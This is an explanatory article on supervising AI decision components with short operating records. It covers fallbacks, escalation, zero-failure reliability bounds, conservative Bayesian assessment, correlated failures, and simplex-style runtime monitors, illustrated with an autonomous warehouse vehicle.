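# Supervising AI decision systems that have little operating experience: fallbacks, escalation and readiness for more autonomy

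## Why does an AI with little operating experience need supervision and a fallback?

Organisations often let an AI system make real decisions before anyone has watched it long enough to know how often it fails. Supervising it means deciding what can stop it, which decisions it must pass to a person, and what evidence would justify giving it more or less freedom. Safety engineers faced similar problems with aircraft and nuclear plants long before machine learning, but their methods only partly apply to AI.

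When a self-driving vehicle has moved pallets around a warehouse for 400 hours without an accident, its owner knows less about the next hour than they might assume from the clean record. If that hour resembles the earlier ones, with the same racks and the same staff on the same shifts, the owner can at least rule out very frequent accidents. But a vehicle that averages one accident per 1,000 hours would still have about a two-in-three chance of completing 400 hours without one. If the floor is wet, or a contractor is on a ladder where nobody has stood before, the 400 hours are very little evidence of how the vehicle will perform. The owner usually can't tell in advance which kind of hour is coming.

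The AI that picks the vehicle's route and speed is the decision component, the part of a larger system in which an AI chooses or carries out an action. The 400 hours are its operating experience, the record of how it behaved in real use rather than in tests and simulation. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions under which its maker says it should work, perhaps indoors, on dry and level floors, with loads under a tonne.

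Supervision is everything people and other equipment do to keep the AI within bounds and to find and correct its errors. A fallback takes control when the AI fails or leaves its operational design domain. It can be a simpler controller, a person or a safe stop. For the vehicle, it could be a circuit that cuts the motor when a laser scanner detects anything within a set distance. In escalation, the AI passes only one decision to a person while the system keeps running, as when the vehicle meets a blocked aisle and a dispatcher picks the detour.

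### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide supervision into control and oversight. Control acts before or during an action to prevent a failure, as a speed cap in a vehicle's software does. Oversight mostly comes afterwards, when somebody reviews what happened (by reading the vehicle's logs, for example), repairs what they can and changes the design or the incentives so that it doesn't happen again. Laws and standards tend to call both "human oversight", which obscures a difference that matters in practice.

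The distinction is not strict. Manheim and Homewood also count governance as oversight, whenever it takes place, and they allow for "active" oversight, in which a person watches the system in real time and triggers a control if something looks wrong. This arrangement is usually called human on the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision, or each important one, before it takes effect.

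The distinction matters because only some harm can be reversed. A bank that finds a fraudulent payment the next day can often reverse it, so review after the fact is useful there. Where harm is permanent, as with a crushed foot, the owner needs control. That requires either that someone has written down in advance what the system may and may not do, or that a person can judge the situation fast enough to step in. Manheim and Homewood point out that a car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise in real time. They conclude that meaningful supervision is impossible in some deployments, and that having a human in the loop doesn't by itself show that supervision is meaningful in any deployment.

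### Autonomy, consequence and time to check

How much supervision a system needs depends partly on how much it may do by itself. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, distinguishes four levels of autonomy:

- Information: the AI supplies data and people draw the conclusions, as with a screen that shows where every pallet is.
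- Advice: the AI suggests an action, and nothing happens until a person accepts it.
- Limited control: the AI takes simple actions of narrow scope without asking, such as adjusting a speed up to a fixed limit, while an operator can intervene or veto.
- Full autonomy: the AI plans complex sequences of actions across several connected systems, probably with little human oversight. A vehicle that chose its own routes, opened fire doors and redirected other vehicles would belong here.

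Real systems straddle these levels, as Adelard acknowledges. A companion document, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), rates the relative risk as low for information and advice, medium for limited control and high for full autonomy. It warns that advice can still be very risky if it misleads an operator during a critical operation. It recommends developing and trying out assurance techniques on systems up to limited control before tackling full autonomy.

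A level of autonomy describes who acts but not what happens when the action is wrong, which requires a second scale. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission plot the consequence of failure against autonomy in a chart with four regions.

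| Consequence of failure | AI informs or assists a human decision | AI decides, with human supervision or almost alone |
|---|---|---|
| Could seriously affect safety or security | Region three: for example, help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region four: for example, AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
| Little or no effect on safety or security | Region one: most flexibility in deployment | Region two: less time for people to respond to faults |

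Regions three and four differ in whether there is time to verify the AI's output before it is used. In region three, such as when an AI helps to design a safety system, engineers can verify the output before anyone acts on it. In region four, such as when an AI runs a protection algorithm, a person might be able to verify the output in principle, but not in a reasonable time. Safety then depends on the AI working properly, or on a more robust component that copes when it doesn't.

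In the warehouse, a vehicle travelling at two metres a second towards a worker four metres away leaves two seconds for somebody to notice, understand and brake. This is a region four case, and a supervisor with a stop button is a poor safeguard. If the same company used an AI to propose a new layout for its racks, that would be a region three case. A bad layout could injure people just as severely, but an engineer would have a week to find the flaw. The week helps only if the engineer checks the layout well, so the three regulators ask for a robust verification process in region three, where an error that nobody finds can still do serious damage.

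Placing a system on the chart is a judgement that can be wrong. The three regulators describe an AI that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and identifies jobs the operator could skip. Less maintenance could cause more spurious turbine shutdowns, each followed by a reactor shutdown, and so place more demands on the reactor's safety systems, even though the AI looks harmless. The regulators present the chart as a way of thinking about risk and do not claim that it measures risk.

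### Why a short record matters more for a learned component

New conventional software also starts with no operating record, but engineers routinely put it into safety systems because they have other evidence. Adelard explains that in the British nuclear sector, the case for a computer-based system rests on proof of excellent work at every stage from specification to commissioning, and on an independent and thorough assessment of the finished product. If both are strong, a short operating record is tolerable.

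Both legs weaken when the component learned its behaviour from data, because they assume a complete specification, a statement of the right output for every input, against which someone can check the design and the code. A learned component usually doesn't have one. Nobody can write down the correct response to every possible camera image of a warehouse aisle, and Adelard observes that if someone could, they could probably build the function without AI. The training data serve as the specification instead, and they may not match what the designers intended.

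Passing tests also gives much less assurance about untested inputs for a learned model than for a conventional system. An engineer who tests a conventional braking controller at 10 and 20 kilometres an hour can reasonably expect sensible behaviour at 15. A learned model's output can change abruptly between two tested inputs, with odd exceptions that no test caught. Fixing errors is also awkward, because correcting one means changing the data or the model, which alters behaviour on all inputs and may introduce new errors elsewhere.

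The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that existing methods have trouble recognising when an input falls outside what the training data covered, so an AI may carry on as if conditions hadn't changed. The report also compares typical error rates with safety requirements. An error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, while critical subsystems are expected to have failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since a wrong label need not cause an accident and a vehicle sees the same obstacle in many successive frames. But no plausible correction for these differences would close the gap, and the National Academies consider it essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone.

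Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that a driving test is enough for people but not for machines. The test relies on a minimum age, supervised instruction and long experience of how human abilities develop, and a machine that passes it has none of that background. The same reasoning explains why a newly hired forklift driver can get a licence after a short test, despite also having no complete specification.

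So the operating record has to carry more of the weight for a learned component, just when there is least of it.

### Can anyone state the failure probability?

Failure probability is the chance that a single decision, mile or hour of operation ends in a defined failure. In September 2024 the three regulators wrote that no method existed to quantify it for an AI component within a system. That seems too strong if taken literally, because anyone can run a component on 10,000 cases, count the errors and bound the error rate for further cases drawn in the same way. It is hard to extend that bound to next year's cases, and the National Academies note that statistical guarantees of this kind rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

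This has not changed much for the AI component taken alone. In March 2026 Adelard still judged it infeasible for an AI component to achieve the reliability of conventional software. Its route map uses the severity of failures and how easily monitors or people can detect them. It leaves the frequency of failures out of its table of consequences because frequency may be hard to determine. In April 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) repeated that research had found no suitable way to assure safety and security where an AI's failure has significant consequences.

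The outlook for whole systems is better. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now sees signs that suitable architecture, meaning the way other components surround and limit the AI, may make it possible to demonstrate safety adequately in some applications. It had just examined two uses with industry, reading X-ray images of welds and characterising nuclear waste, and found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation. Both involved models that do one task and do not keep learning in service. People can check the output of such models more easily than that of a general-purpose generative system, so the finding applies mainly to models of this kind.

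### The circular problem

Only using the warehouse vehicle can therefore produce the evidence that it is safe, yet everyone would like that evidence before it is used. Koopman and Wagner call this a "cyclic dependency" and illustrate it with a very generous test programme for a self-driving car: 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded road data and checked against 10 million miles of real road tests. A type of event that occurs once in 100 million miles on average has a better than one-in-three chance of being absent from the recordings, and about a nine-in-ten chance of being absent from the road tests. There may be a great many such types, and together they would occur far more often than once in 100 million miles.

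Koopman and Wagner would require less confidence on the first day and much more work afterwards. The developer tests as far as is practicable, follows sound engineering practice and must reach a reasonable expectation that the system is safe enough. Deployment can then start with a small pilot, and data from the field, including near misses, reduce the uncertainty. This approach relies heavily on the developer's good faith, and the public bears the risk if the expectation was wrong. Koopman and Wagner recognise this, so they insist on a strong safety culture and don't accept the promise of later updates as an excuse for a poor first version. Waiting also prolongs harm when people are getting hurt doing the job the old way. The three regulators give the example of AI that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, the sealed cabinet in which staff handle radioactive material, where the reduced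 dose to workers may far outweigh the risk of damage to the box.

Supervision and a fallback make the bargain easier to defend because they limit the harm if the expectation turns out to be wrong. Suppose, pessimistically, that the vehicle's AI steers at an obstacle once every 10 hours, and that the scanner and brake fail to stop it once in 10,000 such occasions. Collisions then happen about once in 100,000 hours, provided the two kinds of failure are unrelated. The owner needs a cautious estimate of the AI's unknown failure rate and good evidence about the scanner and brake, which are simple enough to test by conventional means.

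The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) summarises a 2023 pilot that recommended phasing in AI systems to build confidence and experience. By 2026 the regulator was suggesting that extra preventive or protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and initial operation, until operators understand the risks better.

In some uses, no conventional equipment can take over to prevent the consequences of a failure. Where those consequences are grave enough, the three regulators think it would be very hard to justify using AI at all. A fallback can also stop working when the system is put to a different use. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that responds to trouble by pulling over and waiting for instructions. A passenger will notice that the car has stopped, but if the same car is used for deliveries with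 nobody inside, it may sit there unnoticed.

A working fallback also keeps the AI's mistakes out of the accident log. If the AI drives at a worker eleven times in those 400 hours and the scanner stops the vehicle just short each time, the log will be empty, and an owner who counts only accidents will wrongly think the AI has driven safely.

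## How much does a short record of safe operation prove?

Suppose the warehouse owner corrects this by logging an AI failure every time the scanner forces a stop, and the log is still empty. The owner can then draw a conclusion about the AI itself, and a short calculation shows how strongly the record supports it. The calculation assumes that all decisions are equally likely to fail and that failures are independent, which is often the weakest part of the argument.

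### The zero-failure bound

Call the failure probability of a single decision p. If p is the same every time and no outcome affects another, one decision goes well with probability 1 − p, and n decisions in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a long clean run very unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would have given the clean run less than a 5 percent chance, so the borderline value satisfies

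(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability. It is very close to 3/n once n reaches about 100, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Decisions without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0099, about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.0010, about 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0000010, about 1 in a million |

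An AI that checks 3,000 invoices a day would reach the last row of the table in under three years, while one that advises on ten patients a day would need about 820 years. The same rule applies to hours of operation. After 400 hours without a failure, the vehicle's owner can rule out a failure rate higher than about one per 133 hours, but not a lower one.

The 95 percent figure means that if a vehicle's failure probability were above the limit, at least 95 out of every 100 such tests would include a failure. The chance that this particular vehicle is below the limit may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

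One failure weakens the result considerably. The upper limit on the failure rate is now the p that would give no more than one failure in n decisions only 5 percent of the time, which is about 4.7/n. With one failure in 3,000 decisions, the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. Getting back to 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 decisions in all, with no second failure.

If a tester would stop after 3,000 clean decisions but extends the test to 4,740 when a failure occurs, a system that truly fails once in 1,000 decisions has two ways to pass. Its chance of passing is then about 7.6 percent instead of 5. The tester therefore has to decide how to treat failures before the test begins.

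### Road deaths

Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If each mile is treated as one trial, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

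Less serious events are much easier to test because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires about 4 million miles without a reported injury. For reported crashes, it requires about 1.6 million miles without a crash. So a developer could have reasonable evidence about crashes while knowing almost nothing about deaths.

Kalra and Paddock treat even 275 million miles as a lower bound, since real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes. Estimating a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Safer cars would have to be driven even farther because they would have fewer deaths per mile.

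A larger fleet takes less time to cover the same distance, and 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks. But a company would have to deploy all 10,000 cars on public roads before it had that evidence.

### The impossibility results of 1993

Software engineers had reached similar conclusions two decades earlier, for much stricter reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, and they add that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

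Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could do better by fixing each fault as they find it and extrapolating the improvement. In data they took from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

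Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 1.3 years. Some AI decision systems act rarely. But somebody also has to judge whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than running the program.

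Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why a target like one failure in a billion hours is not absurd. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure over 30 years. They also explain that debugging slows down because testers tend to meet the frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

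These results concern extreme reliability targets. Many AI systems don't need a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion, and a few thousand decisions without a failure are useful evidence that a system meets a target of one in 1,000. But the results do show that a few months of use without a failure don't prove a system is extremely reliable.

### Will the next stretch go as well as the last?

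An owner usually cares less about p than about whether next month will be as safe as this one. Bayesian statistics can be used to estimate the chance of that because it treats p as uncertain. The owner starts with a prior, their initial belief about how likely each possible value of p is, and then gives more weight to the values that make the observed results likely.

A simple choice is the uniform prior, under which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n successes, the chance that the next m decisions all succeed is the average of (1 − p)^(n+m) under the prior divided by the average of (1 − p)^n, which equals (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is barely more than one half unless n is small.

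So an owner with 3,000 clean decisions has only about an even chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean, and the same is true for 3 million. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same result for running time, using a slightly different prior to represent ignorance. An observer with no other knowledge must watch a program run for a billion hours without failing before the odds are even that it will run for another billion without failing.

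This result is pessimistic partly because the uniform prior is pessimistic. It gives a system an even chance of failing more than half the time, and nobody would put a system with those odds to work. A better-informed owner could start from a more favourable prior and would need less evidence. The danger is that the conclusion then rests on the prior instead of the evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially believe it before the test begins.

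### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference combines modest prior beliefs with operating data and reports the worst conclusion consistent with both. It spares the assessor from inventing a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, adapted it to driverless cars. It works as follows when there have been no failures:

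1. The assessor picks a demanding engineering goal, ε, and states a confidence θ that the system's failure probability is at or below it. For example, θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0001. The assessor says nothing about how belief is spread on either side of ε.
2. The assessor picks a less demanding limit, b, that the system has to meet, such as 0.001.
3. Out of all the priors that fit these statements, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in b. It puts the whole 90 percent exactly at ε, where a good system is as bad as it can be. It puts the other 10 percent just above b, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. (If the bad system failed half the time, a handful of successes would expose it.)
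4. Bayes' theorem then updates this prior with n successes.

The resulting worst-case confidence that the failure probability is at most b is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the good system, which is a confidence of 0.90. Each success multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − b), or about 1.0009. After 1,000 successes the odds are about 22 to 1 and confidence is about 0.957. After 3,000 the odds are about 134 to 1 and confidence is about 0.993.

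The choice of θ makes an enormous difference. With the same ε and b, the formula requires the following numbers of clean decisions for 95 percent confidence:

| Prior confidence θ | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 5,710 |
| 0.5 | about 3,270 |
| 0.9 | about 830 |
| 0.95 | none |

The zero-failure bound requires about 3,000, so the method doesn't help an assessor who thinks the system has only an even chance of meeting its goal.

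Zhao and colleagues ran the same comparison for road deaths. They calculated how many miles without a death would give 95 percent confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. With 90 percent prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. With 10 percent prior confidence, they need 476 million. These figures apply to a single version of the car in unchanging conditions.

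No amount of failure-free driving supports a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor stated no belief about values below it. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit does not generally give the highest expected failure rate, so an assessor who substitutes one for the other may mistake an optimistic answer for a cautious one.

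A failure changes the worst-case prior. Suppose the assessor in the running example also believes that no such system could fail less than once in a million decisions. After a failure, the worst-case prior puts the good 90 percent at that one-in-a-million floor, because a system that reliable would hardly ever have produced the failure. The assessor then needs about 7,660 decisions, including the failure, instead of 830 decisions without one. If the assessor sets no floor and allows that the system could be perfect, one failure permanently reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, since a perfect system can't have failed.

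The effect is even larger on the roads. For a claim of about four deaths per billion miles, the formula with θ = 0.9 requires about 186 million miles without a death. After one death, Zhao and colleagues require 3.88 billion miles. A company that attributed the death to bad luck and wanted to continue would need to drive about twenty times as far as planned.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the method to the owner's question about the next stretch of work. They compared it with the uniform prior, which requires 4,602 clean decisions to give a 99 percent chance that the next 46 will succeed. Then they kept only a rough outline of that prior: how much belief it places on a failure probability below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The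 worst prior that fits this outline requires 46,861 clean decisions. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 for the uniform prior and 52,320 for the worst prior. The uniform prior contains unsupported detail, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance, and that detail cuts the required testing by about nine-tenths when there are no failures.

### Where can the prior confidence come from?

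An assessor under pressure to approve a system can choose θ = 0.95 and skip the testing. The method protects against invented detail in the prior but not against an inflated θ.

Zhao and colleagues suggest setting θ by starting from the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved as good as hoped after long use. The assessor should lower that fraction to allow for doubts about the data, and may raise it after failure-free simulation. Any simulated runs used to set θ must be left out of n so that they aren't counted twice.

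A track record from earlier products is hard to establish, however. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If we start from ignorance, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would justify θ = 0.9. But somebody has to show that each of those eight products met the goal. By the zero-failure bound, that takes about 30,000 failure-free decisions per product when ε is 0.0001. For the car that is 100 times safer than a human driver, it takes about 27 billion miles per product, and no developer has eight earlier designs with that kind of record.

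Experience with earlier products is evidence about a new one only if they resemble it, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. Mathematical proof is also of limited help, because it concerns a formal description that may not match the actual software or its surroundings. A learned component often lacks a complete formal description.

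The best source of a high θ, and the one Zhao and colleagues mainly hope to use, is a simple safety subsystem that doesn't rely on machine learning, like the scanner and brake on the warehouse vehicle. Such equipment is easy to test, and many similar devices already have long records. The claim then concerns collisions by the whole vehicle, and the AI's own error rate may still be poor. For the learned component alone, a θ of 0.9 at a demanding ε is very hard to defend, and an owner would do better to use the zero-failure bound.

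### When failures come in clusters

Every figure so far, including those from 2025, assumes that each decision has the same chance of failure, regardless of how earlier decisions turned out. But real failures often occur in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car that makes a run of mistakes after driving conditions suddenly change. A program's first failure can also corrupt its internal state, making the next failure more likely.

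They use a model that the statistician J. Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters, the failure probability p and the probability λ that one failure is immediately followed by another. The decisions are independent if λ equals p, and failures cluster if λ is larger.

A system that fails once in 1,000 decisions on average has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 decisions without a failure, if its failures are independent. If λ is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, and the chance rises to 74 percent. The long-run failure rate is the same, but there are only a tenth as many bursts as there would be independent failures. An owner who knew about the bursts would have to raise the limit on the failure rate from 3/n to roughly 30/n, so 3,000 decisions without a failure would support a limit no lower than 1 in 100.

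In the warehouse, errors might come in bursts on days when the floor is wet, so the natural unit to count would be days rather than decisions. Thirty clean days with 100 decisions each are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and that record is still consistent with trouble on nearly one day in ten.

Conditions the vehicle hasn't met yet are a related problem. The zero-failure bound covers rare hazards if every decision was equally likely to involve them. If one decision in 10,000 involves a contractor on a ladder and the AI always gets it wrong, then p is one in 10,000, well below the upper limit supported by 3,000 decisions without a failure. But if the record runs from May to September, none of those decisions could have involved ice in the loading bay, so the bound doesn't apply to January. A change of site or software version can also invalidate the assumption that every decision was equally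 likely to involve a given hazard.

The owner usually doesn't know whether failures cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, therefore let the assessor state how strongly they suspect that outcomes are positively correlated (φ). With any such suspicion, worst-case confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero.

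This looks perverse, but the running example shows the reason. If the assessor has no belief in negative correlation, the worst-case confidence becomes

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)].

The last term doesn't shrink as n grows. It stands for a bad system with perfectly correlated outcomes, which either fails every test or passes every test, and so has the same chance of a clean record however long the test lasts. The good system still fails once in 10,000 decisions, so a very long clean run counts against it. With a doubt of only 1 percent, the results are:

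| Successes | Confidence, independence certain | Confidence, 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| 3,000 | 0.993 | 0.979 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 0.971 |
| 30,000 | above 0.999 | 0.818 |
| 50,000 | above 0.999 | 0.378 |

Doubt about whether the tests are independent matters little for a record of a few thousand decisions, but it becomes serious when the owner wants to use a very long record to support a very strong claim. In an example from Salako and Zhao with 100,000 failure-free tests, the 99 percent upper limit on the failure probability is 0.000047 if the tests are independent. A 0.35 percent doubt about their independence raises the limit to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

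Salako and Zhao argue that some ordinary mistakes produce perfect correlation, where a system passes every test but fails a tenth of the time in service. The tests may all be too easy, or whatever checks the answers may miss the failures. A driving log would be misleading in the same way if a safety driver corrected the AI without recording it. This worst case is extreme, but an assessor needs a reason other than the clean record to exclude it.

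The problem eases in two situations. The first is when a system is simple enough that it may contain no faults. A perfect system could then explain any number of successes, so worst-case confidence keeps rising to a ceiling just short of certainty. Salako and Zhao apply this to a nuclear plant's protection software but don't think it is reasonable for driverless cars that rely on machine learning. The second is when the system has a few failures, because a mixture of successes and failures rules out perfect correlation. The owner then needs far more successes to make up for the failures, but confidence can eventually approach certainty if the prior doubt about correlation wasn't too strong.

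An owner whose log shows no errors therefore gains more from testing the specific reasons to doubt the record than from adding another 10,000 similar decisions. For the warehouse vehicle, the owner could wet the floor, put a dummy on a ladder in the aisle, and stage a few known errors to see whether the log records them.

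## What should take over when the AI fails or meets unfamiliar conditions?

In some of those staged tests, the vehicle will probably drive at the dummy. The owner can retrain the AI, but that may introduce new errors elsewhere. The alternative is to accept that the AI sometimes fails and show that the vehicle as a whole is still safe enough. Adelard identifies three claims that could support this:

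- Failure of the AI is harmless. Whatever the AI outputs, the rest of the system can use it without creating a hazard.
- Something else prevents the harm. The AI could cause an accident, but other equipment or a person steps in first.
- The AI removes a larger risk than it adds. Some of its failures will do harm, but using it prevents worse harm.

Most systems need a mixture of approaches. If the AI in a driverless forklift chooses a bad order for collecting pallets, it may do no harm, but its steering needs a scanner and a brake as a backup. If a few collisions still happen, the owner has to argue that forklifts with human drivers cause more.

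To claim that failure is harmless, the owner has to know every output the AI could produce. Simple limits outside the AI can restrict its outputs to a known range. If an AI adjusts a cooling fan and a conventional circuit keeps the speed between 30 and 60 percent, engineers only have to show that every speed in that range is safe. If it adjusts several settings at once, they have to show this for every combination. Adelard points out that a random number generator would pass the same test, so the owner also needs a reason to prefer the AI to ordinary equipment.

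The claim about a larger risk compares two accident rates, and a new system's record is usually too short to estimate one of them. In Adelard's example, several small autonomous vehicles replace one large vehicle. Each crash should do less damage, but identical vehicles can share a fault and all fail in the same way. So when a system has little operating experience, most of the argument has to depend on something else preventing the harm.

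### The simplex architecture

The usual fallback design comes from computer scientist Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort lists. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but engineers have proved it correct. The fast program can rearrange the list but can't add, delete or change any item. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program has many errors.

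This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting it. A steering command is harder to check because there may be no agreed right answer. Sha's solution is to reject a command only if the system might be unable to recover after carrying it out. All other commands go ahead, even if they are poor ones.

A simplex architecture has a capable but untrusted controller, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second while recovery is still possible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the trusted controller doesn't have to do the same job as the untrusted one. For example, a brake can back up an AI that delivers pallets.

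Engineers have to work out where recovery stops being possible. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. For a simple machine, engineers can calculate the region from which the trusted controller is certain to recover it. They can also compute every state the machine could reach from its current state, but this may take too much computing power in real time. When the surroundings are too complicated for equations, they can set a safety envelope, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. Nesti and colleagues tested a calculated region on a motor-driven pendulum that falls over unless balanced, and a safety envelope on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. In both experiments, switching to the trusted controller prevented failures that the learned component would have caused.

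### When the monitor must act

The warehouse vehicle's safety envelope is simple to calculate. Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 metres a second, starts braking 0.5 seconds after the scanner detects something, and then slows by 1 metre a second every second. It covers 0.5 × 2 = 1 metre before braking starts and 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres while braking, so the monitor must act when the obstacle is 3 metres away. If a worker is standing 4 metres away, the AI has half a second to steer around them before the monitor has to take over.

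The figure of 3 metres depends on the conditions:

| Conditions | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s, dry floor, worker standing still | 3 m |
| 3 m/s, dry floor, worker standing still | 6 m |
| 2 m/s, wet floor that halves the braking, worker standing still | 5 m |
| 2 m/s, dry floor, worker walking towards the vehicle at 1 m/s | 5.5 m |
| 2 m/s, wet floor, worker walking towards the vehicle at 1 m/s | 9.5 m |

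A monitor set to 3 metres would let the vehicle hit a stationary worker at about 1.4 metres a second on the wet floor. Setting it to 9.5 metres would cover every case in the table, but the vehicle would keep stopping for people who were in no danger. Halving the speed to 1 metre a second reduces the 9.5 metres to 4. Slowing down is often the best response to doubt, because it also gives the AI more time to identify what is ahead. The National Academies recommend slowing down when a car can't identify an object 100 metres away.

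The system also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI regains control as soon as the vehicle stops, it may edge forward, trigger the brake and edge forward again. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. A common remedy is to require a larger clear distance for returning control than for braking. For example, if the brake acts at 3 metres, the AI might regain control only when the way is clear for 5 metres.

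Later designs keep the same structure. Safety engineers use the term runtime assurance for checking an untrusted component while it operates, instead of proving beforehand that it will behave correctly. A common version in driverless cars is doer/checker/fallback. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a driving channel that proposes each movement and a separate channel that can approve it, reject it or switch to a fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception, where the AI and a simpler safety component cooperate to detect what is around the vehicle.

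### What a monitor can detect

Adelard divides monitors into those that watch the AI's environment, its health and its behaviour.

An environment monitor checks whether conditions are still inside the operational design domain. This is easy for a temperature or a position on a map, but it is much harder to tell whether a camera image shows the kind of aisle the AI was trained on. The owner can define a narrower domain that ordinary sensors can check, or change the surroundings to suit the AI. For example, if the vehicle's cameras need good light, the owner can install more lamps and a light meter that stops the vehicle when the aisle gets too dark.

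Developers also train detectors to recognise unfamiliar inputs directly. Such a detector compares a new input with what the AI learned in training. The National Academies explain that this can fail because a neural network tends to learn only the features it needs for its training task. If the training images never varied in some respect, an object that is new in that respect can look familiar to the detector. For example, a sheet of clear plastic hanging across an aisle might register as an empty aisle. Adelard advises against relying heavily on these detectors. It recommends making the AI itself cope better with unfamiliar inputs and working out in advance what would happen if one went undetected.

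A health monitor checks the AI's internal state, usually through a confidence score. A developer can train the AI to produce a score with each answer, derive one from the strength of its output signal, or test whether the answer changes when the input changes slightly. All three methods depend on the AI, so whatever corrupts the answer may also corrupt the score. Adelard says such a score should not be treated as a probability or used in a reliability calculation.

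The National Academies are more hopeful and want every learned component to give calibrated scores, so that answers with a score of 99 percent are right 99 percent of the time. But they acknowledge that calibration assumes a particular mix of operating conditions. The scores may therefore be accurate on ordinary days but wrong when a contractor brings in equipment the AI has never seen, which is when the owner most needs them. The scores can still help decide which routine cases a person should review, but they are a poor basis for deciding when to brake.

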